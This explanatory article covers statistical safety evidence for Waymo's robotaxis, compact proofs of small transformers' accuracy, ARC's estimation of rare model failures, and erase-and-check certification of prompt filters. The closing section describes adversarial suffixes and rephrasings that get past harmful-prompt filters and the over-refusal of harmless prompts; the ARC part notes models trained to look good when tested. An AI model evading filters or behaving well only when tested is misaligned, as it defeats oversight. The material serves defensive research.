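Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how many. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound from the first section, with each mile as one trial, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than this if the fleet has no deaths in

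n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same claim about injuries.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant, but it still holds for a mixture of easy and difficult miles if future driving has the same mixture.

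The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. If every fatal crash killed two people, fatal crashes would be half as frequent at the same death rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then have a 22% chance, rather than 5%, of driving 275 million miles without a death. A software fault shared by every car could also cluster deaths.

### Safe fleets that fail the test

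A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles. It would have only a 22% chance of no deaths, so it would fail a zero-death test 78% of the time. This is the same false-negative rate as in the first section, for the system with half the permitted failure rate.

A test that allows some deaths rejects fewer safe fleets but takes more miles. In each row of the table, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing.

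| Deaths allowed | Miles required | Fleet twice as safe fails | Fleet ten times as safe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 435 million | 69% | 8% |
| 3 | 711 million | 54% | 1% |
| 5 | 964 million | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 23% | under 0.1% |

Testers have to choose the row in advance. If a company plans a zero-death test and switches to the one-death test after the first death, a fleet no safer than human drivers passes 7.6% of the time.

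Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating that improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. One company has since driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver, but it drove most of them while running a public taxi service, so the conclusion still holds.

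### Waymo's record up to June 2026

That company is Waymo, which reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
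|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals follow from the counts if crashes are independent and the human benchmark is exactly right. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%.

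The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the underlying numbers, 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, which put the 95% interval for the reduction at roughly 60% to 76%. The crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

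Companies must report even minor contact between vehicles, so the IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they kept only 22% of 736 reports from all operators. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage. The researchers therefore judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

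### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the 32% that federal researchers estimate people never report. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

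The benchmark also varies greatly between cities. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 73% lower than even the Los Angeles benchmark. For serious injuries, the interval would include no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

A harder question is whether the average driver is the right standard. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It instead offers a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims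 and 90% fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). This comparison accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but not for drunk, tired or distracted drivers.

Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Severe crashes are less likely on slower streets. Waymo's weighting by area should account for part of this difference, but it cannot adjust for individual streets or the time of day.

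Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver and often no passengers, so there are fewer people in it to injure. Waymo answers that its counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the reduction.

The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on city streets in these areas. They don't establish the same for comparisons with attentive, sober drivers, for freeways or for other companies' cars.

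### Whether the miles bound deaths yet

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the RAND figure. If nobody had died, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Earlier in 2026, Waymo was already driving over 4 million miles a week, so another week would have brought the bound below 1.09.

But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona newspaper article, describes the crash, citing a federal report. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

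The article covers federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026, so there may have been other deaths outside that period. Waymo's total includes three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless the total is missing a police report. One fatal crash gives an upper bound of 1.7 per 100 million miles and three give 2.9, both well above 1.09. If there has been only one fatal crash and no more follow, Waymo will reach the 435 million miles needed for a one-death test around spring 2027.

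Even then, 1.09 would be a crude standard, because it is a national average that includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. The units also differ. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's rate of involvement in fatal crashes should therefore be compared with the human rate of involvement, which is higher than the rate of crashes. Waymo has published such a benchmark for fatal crashes but doesn't yet report a result against it, because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. The data don't yet support a bound showing fewer deaths than human drivers.

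### Adding prior beliefs without choosing a full prior

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know before the cars reach the road, such as simulation results or the design of a backup system that can stop the car. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible death rates, and updates it as miles accumulate. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when deaths are rare the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

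Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND question. Its assessor is 90% confident that the fleet meets an engineering goal of being 100 times as safe as human drivers, and assumes nothing about the other 10% except that no car can be perfect.

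After a run without deaths, the worst prior has only two points. The 90% is exactly at the goal, because a clean record would be stronger evidence for any safer rate. The 10% is just above the human death rate, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. The assessor wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. The prior already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the clean miles need to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles.

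The result depends mostly on the prior. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so the miles alone are weak evidence. With 10% prior confidence in the goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. With 50% it is 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, and with 95% it is zero. The method guarantees that the calculation doesn't overstate safety for a given prior confidence, but it can't check whether the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved safe.

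By their formula, a single death raises the requirement with 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the ordinary one-death test. The requirement rises because the worst prior now moves the 90% from the goal to the lowest rate the assessor allows, one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so one is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. If the assessor could justify placing the whole 90% exactly at the goal, about 500 million miles would be enough. Waymo's record therefore doesn't yield the fatality bound under these beliefs either.

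An assessor who is cautious about one quantity may also still be too optimistic about another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the average death rate is not the worst for confidence in a bound, and that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. Vague records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either brake unnecessarily or fail to brake. If the log shows that the monitor made an error but not which kind, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still claim too much.

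The assumption that miles are independent also remains. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes it by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another.

### New software, new cities and different weather

A bound established for one version of the software applies to the next only if the new version is no more dangerous. Without any belief about how the two compare, the count of miles restarts at zero. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Driving that far without a death would bound the rate only at about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure. If new releases arrive faster than a fleet can drive 275 million miles, no single version will drive enough to bound its rate at the human figure.

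Waymo pools all its releases in its figures. The company argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent versions account for most of the driving. It uses a separate internal process, including simulations and other tests, to decide whether a release is safe enough. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect on road safety, but the average can be good even when a recent version is bad.

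Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's evidence carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has just met its bound with 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million, more than the old version did. The worst prior consistent with 80% confidence puts the remaining 20% on the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. The old version cannot rule this out no matter how many more clean miles it drives, so confidence in the new version stays below 78% until the new version has driven some miles itself.

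A history of improvement doesn't remove the problem, because one update can make the car worse even if the trend continues on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a forecast based on the trend would miss the setback until the next failure. For the same reason, they advise against judging safety by a drop in how often human test drivers take over.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how uncertain the effect of an update can be. US law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, and Waymo's cars had driven past several such buses. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a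 recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was longer and the fleet had grown. The regulator has not reached a finding.

Changing the driving software might not remove the cause of one of the later incidents. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Nobody was hurt, so the incident appears in no crash rate. A bound on crashes doesn't count illegal passing unless it leads to a crash, such as when a car hits a child stepping out from behind the bus.

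Moving to a new city weakens the evidence in the same way as changing the software, and Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both. Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Average human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none 15% of the time, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't establish an improvement. The case that the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta depends mainly on the belief that they drive as well there as in Phoenix or San Francisco.

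There is almost no record of driving in snow to transfer, because none of the five areas gets much of it. A fleet could meet the RAND standard in these cities and still be dangerous in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo has also driven few miles on freeways, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for introducing a fleet under such uncertainty. The operator starts with a small deployment and expands it only as safe driving raises a lower bound on the probability that the next stretch will be free of failures. This limits the harm if the prior beliefs were wrong, but the first miles in each new setting still expose the public to a risk that nobody has yet bounded.

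## Small transformers and proven lower bounds on accuracy

If a network reads only a few small numbers, one can compute its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input. But the number of inputs soon becomes too large for this, and nobody can test a driverless car in every situation. To get a guarantee with less computation, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how small networks solve a task, then used that account to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all inputs without running them all.

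### Networks that find the largest of four numbers

They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly on average. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences, far too many to check.

To find out how the networks do this, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it computes. Three parts of the network affect the score of each possible answer:

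- Attention gives every number in the sequence a share of the total weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.
- Copying turns those shares into scores. A number with all the attention would raise its own score about 21.7 above the others on average.
- A direct path lets the last number in the sequence affect the scores without passing through attention. These effects are typically about 2.5 in size and do nothing useful.

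The network outputs the number with the highest score, which is nearly always the largest number in the sequence.

### Proving accuracy without running every sequence

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Any sequence can be simplified by keeping its largest and last numbers and filling the other places with copies of at most one other number from the sequence. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all these simplified versions, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers. It shows that the network's accuracy is at least 95.3%, using about a four-millionth of the computation needed to run the network on every sequence.

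Shorter proofs bound the parts of the network separately, so they don't have to go through every combination of three. In simplified form, they work as follows:

1. Choose a largest number, such as 40, and a gap, such as 2. Consider all sequences in which the other numbers are smaller by at least that gap.
2. Compute the lowest share of attention that the largest number can get in any of these sequences.
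3. Assume that the rest of the attention goes to whichever smaller number most helps a wrong answer, and compute the lead that the correct answer still has.
4. Separately, find the last number whose direct effect would reduce that lead the most, and subtract that effect.
5. If the lead is still positive against every wrong answer, count all these sequences as correct. Otherwise count them as wrong.
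6. Repeat for the other cases. The share of sequences counted as correct is a lower bound on the accuracy.

The average values above give only a rough illustration, since the real proof uses worst-case values. If the sequence is 38, 38, 38 and 40 in some order, 40 gets 80% of the attention and its score leads that of 38 by about 13. The direct path can lower the score of 40 by 2.5 and raise that of 38 by 2.5, which still leaves a lead of about 8. If the other three numbers are 39, 40 gets only 53% of the attention and leads by 1.5. Subtracting 5 makes the lead negative, so the proof counts the sequence as wrong. The network may well answer it correctly, because the direct path seldom reduces the lead by the full 5.

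Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks and checked the method on another 604 networks with sequences of various lengths. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the strategies.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% (exact) | 141 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
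| Bound the parts separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Approximate the direct path, with a careful error bound | 63.3% | 2 million |
| Approximate the direct path, with a crude error bound | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The proof that checks combinations of three numbers misses about 5% of the correct answers, and the one that bounds the parts separately misses about 30%. These false negatives reduce the proven lower bound on accuracy instead of leaving a particular input uncertified.

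The averaging step, which doubles the proved accuracy, addresses the dependency problem from the first section. Suppose we want the lowest value of −y + (y + z), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The answer is −0.1. Bounding the two terms separately gives −10 and −0.1, or −10.1 in total, because the first minimum uses y = 10 and the second uses y = 0. The second term depends mostly on y, so we can move its average over z, which is y, into the first term. The first term is then −y + y, which is 0, and the second is z, so their separate minima add up to −0.1. Gross and colleagues could use this step because they knew which parts of the network barely depend on which numbers.

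### Small errors that add up only in the proof

The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and bound what the approximations leave out. This looks promising for attention because one pattern in the matrix that determines it, giving larger numbers more weight, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the matrix by that pattern gives a usable proof.

But the matrix is itself a product of several others, and approximating each of them before multiplying could save more work. Although the individual errors are small, the proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proved accuracy trivial. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of unexplained errors a key obstacle to extending the method.

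A sum of n terms, each either +ε or −ε, shows how large the effect can be. If all the signs agree, the sum has size nε. If the signs are random and independent, each term has variance ε², so the sum has variance nε² and a typical size of ε√n. With 10,000 terms of size 0.001, the worst case is 10 and the typical size is 0.1.

If the correct answer leads by 1, the worst-case bound can't certify it, even though terms with random signs would have less than a one in 10²¹ chance of adding up to more than 1. The worst-case sum of n terms is √n times the typical sum with random signs, so the gap widens as networks grow.

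A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, so the proof can use the smaller figure only if someone first proves that their errors behave like random ones. Adding up the actual errors instead would take the computation that the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up.

### Follow-up work on larger models

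Later proofs cover somewhat richer tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Its account yields tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier accounts did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. It explains the network's ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration. Earlier researchers had described that layer by listing its output for every input, which is no shorter than running the network on all of them.

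In all this work, people had to devise a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using one common list of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the description is off by at most e before a layer, it is off by at most

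Ke + t

after it, where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t is the error that the description of this layer adds. If K is 2 and t is the same in every layer, the bound after ten layers is 1,023t.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. The bounds were informative for single ReLU layers but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same unit, so the crosscoders were trained with a penalty on this overlap. The strongest feature's average share of a unit's input rose from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's description of the model became about 20% less accurate. The trade-off was similar in a 124-million-parameter story model, the largest in its series, and in a family of general language models. These larger tests measured only the effects of the penalty. In this line of work, useful bounds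 on a whole model's accuracy still exist only for toy tasks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on ordinary pretrained transformers because it proves something narrower than a bound on accuracy over all inputs. It certifies that an internal mechanism researchers have observed on one input, such as an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, keeps working under small changes to that input.

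### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, draws a different lesson from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between the network's parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no pattern is also very hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

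ARC proposes to begin with that sort of expectation. Its estimates treat the parts of a network as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relation. ARC calls this kind of argument defeasible because new information about the network can overturn it. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimate roughly follows the proof over combinations of three numbers but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. It is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

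The aim is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in testing. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a program that checks a model's outputs reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions one at a time takes about three million runs, compared with about 10¹⁸ for testing whole outputs.

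In the same example, if we know only the three separate rates, we can prove only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶, because the conditions might always occur together. Assuming independence without proof lowers the figure by a factor of 10¹², but unlike a proved upper bound, this estimate can be too low by the same factor if the assumption is wrong.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. The rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ until someone found a structural reason for the ones. One safety reason ARC gives for this rule is that training may have shaped a model to look good whenever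 people test it.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimation method whose average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method would use the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network, and a person need not be able to understand it.

The conjecture does not specify how to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build it during training, by recording structure as it appears in the weights. Cryptographers generally believe that a finished program can hide how it works from anyone with limited computing power, so examining only the finished network might not be enough. Once they have the explanation, developers could train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe.

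### Tests on random and trained networks

The conjecture gives ARC a standard for testing its estimators, which is to compare their squared error with that of sampling at equal compute. The main published result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network on normally distributed inputs. They compute an approximate description of each layer's activity from that of the previous layer, without running any inputs through the network.

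The toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows why the description has to include the covariance between units. If x is a standard normal variable, each unit has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Adding the means gives the correct mean of y, 0.80. Adding the variances, as if the units were unrelated, gives 0.68, but the true variance is 0.36 because one unit is always off when the other is on. This error would affect later layers, since the average output of a ReLU unit depends on the variance of its input. Including the covariance corrects the error. Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants, which are similar quantities for groups of three or more units and describe how far the activity departs from a normal distribution.

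For networks of fixed depth with polynomial units, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width, once the network is wide and the required error is small. The proof bounds the average error over random weights, so it does not guarantee the error for any particular network.

Experiments on ReLU networks compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth of sampling's error. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

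The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues made the last unit of a four-layer network output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The same amount of computation would have been enough for about 5,700 samples, which is too few to estimate the probability of an event much rarer than one in 5,700. The estimates had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and were more accurate than all the alternatives tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. An error of 30% in either direction would matter little for most safety decisions, but the figure is an average over random networks, so it doesn't limit how far the estimate for one network can fall below the true probability.

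Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One with ten parameters makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences, and ARC derived that rate from the weights with a handful of operations. For a model with 32 parameters, ARC's estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. For one with 432 parameters, ARC identified what several of the units compute but couldn't turn this into an estimate competitive with sampling, and it would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. ARC scores an estimator by adding noise to a model's weights many times and averaging the squared error, because an estimate for a single model might be right by luck. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described matching sampling on models of this size as surprisingly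 difficult.

Methods that don't look inside the model also did best in earlier tests on small language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, ARC's researchers estimated the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias, gave the best results. Methods that used the model's internals came second but still beat plain sampling.

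### The case for keeping proofs

Researchers working on compact proofs don't seem to have published a direct reply to ARC, but their papers suggest one. A proved bound stays true even if the people who proved it missed something about the network, but it gets looser if they missed something important, so a poor explanation can't be mistaken for a good one. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A heuristic estimate, by contrast, can come close to the true accuracy by luck or because its errors cancel.

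ARC has its own measure of how much an explanation leaves out, called surprise accounting, which adds the information in the explanation to the information still needed to account for the result. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, its 256 outputs are as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, or 256 bits. Explaining that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The total can help compare explanations, but a low total doesn't guarantee that an estimate is conservative.

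The two camps are also less opposed than this suggests. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* predicts that better ways of splitting up a model will shrink the errors, which would keep proofs viable. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case may solve the problem of accumulating errors.

The most important objection for safety is that a dangerous behaviour may depend on exactly the relation between parts that the estimator treats as absent. Training a model to lower the estimate could make this more likely, because it also rewards changes that only hide the danger. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays reliable under such training, and relies on watching the training process to get one. It admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve estimates. Direct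 sampling also can't confirm an estimate as low as 10⁻¹⁸, so confidence in it would have to come from the theory and from tests on more common events.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

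## Language-model prompt filters with certified detection

The proofs in the previous section cannot be applied to large language models, so no one can prove that such a model never gives a harmful answer. Major providers therefore run filters that try to recognise harmful prompts before the model answers them. These filters are learned classifiers, and adding text to a harmful prompt can make them miss it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check, which guarantees that added text up to a chosen length cannot hide a harmful prompt that the filter would otherwise catch.

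### Removing tokens until the original prompt reappears

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Erase-and-check needs a filter that labels any text harmful or harmless, and a limit d on the number of added tokens. The simplest version deals with text added at the end of a prompt:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
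3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 texts. Otherwise pass it to the model.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt, and someone appends k tokens to it, where k is at most d. After the procedure removes those k tokens, the original prompt remains. The filter flags it, so the procedure refuses the longer prompt too.

This proof holds for any filter and any added tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. If the filter's answers are partly random, the chance of detecting the longer prompt is at least the filter's chance of flagging the original.

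A majority vote over the shortened texts, similar to randomized smoothing, would give a weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that it could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens, because the filter would have to flag most of the texts instead of one. An attacker gains little by making a harmless prompt look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts, and the filter can refuse after a single flag.

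### What the certificate covers

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on the original harmful prompts, so measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. By the zero-failure bound, DistilBERT's miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as 2.5%.

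The certificate doesn't cover the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed. It also doesn't cover rephrased requests, because removing tokens from the new wording doesn't restore the original. It applies only to the prompt, so it doesn't limit what the model writes in response to a prompt that passes the filter.

Later tests suggest that these omissions matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that detection fell from 91% on public prompts to 24% on newly written ones. Erase-and-check with such a filter would have a certified detection rate of only 24% on the new prompts, although the theorem would still hold. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested prompts whose harmful content was not confined to a removable part, and found that erasing more tokens did not change how many succeeded.

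### Harmless prompts that the procedure refuses

A filter's certified detection rate has to be weighed against the share of harmless prompts it refuses. In the terminology used so far, refusing a harmless prompt is a false negative, although security researchers usually call it a false positive.

Suppose each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. If the errors are independent, 21 checks refuse

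1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 2.1%

of them. In practice the errors are related, because neighbouring versions of a prompt share most of their words. If all the errors fell on the same prompts, the refusal rate would stay at 0.1%. However they are related, it cannot exceed 21 × 0.1%, or 2.1%.

Shortened prompts can be harder to classify than whole ones, though. "Explain how to kill a process in Linux" is harmless, but removing the last four words leaves "Explain how to kill", which seems harmful. Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training and instructed Llama 2 to treat very short, incomplete requests as harmless.

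With d = 20, the procedure refused about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Real users might see more refusals, because few of the test prompts resemble harmful requests. ChatGPT wrote them, and they ask about things like solar energy or the life of Marie Curie. The prompts also average only about 14 tokens, so a typical one has fewer than 20 tokens to remove.

A better filter would not prevent every unwanted refusal. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a harmful request followed by "Do not answer this" may reasonably count as harmless. If the filter flags the request alone, erase-and-check must refuse the full prompt, because its guarantee covers every short addition. The larger d is, the more often an addition can change what the prompt means.

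### Additions anywhere in the prompt

If the added tokens may form a block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try removing every block of up to d tokens. A prompt of n tokens contains n − j + 1 blocks of length j, so the number of checks, including the whole prompt, is

1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2.

If the added tokens may be scattered, the procedure has to try every set of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 40 tokens.

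| Where tokens may be added | Checks for d = 6 | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | 619 billion |

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a different defence, criticises erase-and-check for requiring exponential computation. This is true when adversarial tokens are scattered through the prompt, but when they are all added at the end, the computation grows only in proportion to d.

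More checks also mean more chances of a wrong refusal. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 611 checks would refuse 46% of harmless prompts. In tests with DistilBERT and blocks of up to 30 tokens, the procedure refused only two of 120 harmless prompts (1.7%). Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, but not with one near 46%. Part of the difference is that the test prompts were shorter than 40 tokens and so needed fewer checks. With Llama 2, accuracy and speed deteriorated so much as the blocks grew longer that Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens.

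In these 2023 tests, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics card for blocks of up to 20 tokens. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.3 seconds with two tokens to 4.6 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. When up to six scattered tokens may be removed, a 40-token prompt has about 700 times as many versions to check as a 14-token one, so the certificate for scattered additions is practical only for short prompts.

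Checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens removed from the end took less than 0.03 seconds and still caught over 90% of the attacked prompts. But this variant has no certificate, because it may skip the version that the proof relies on.

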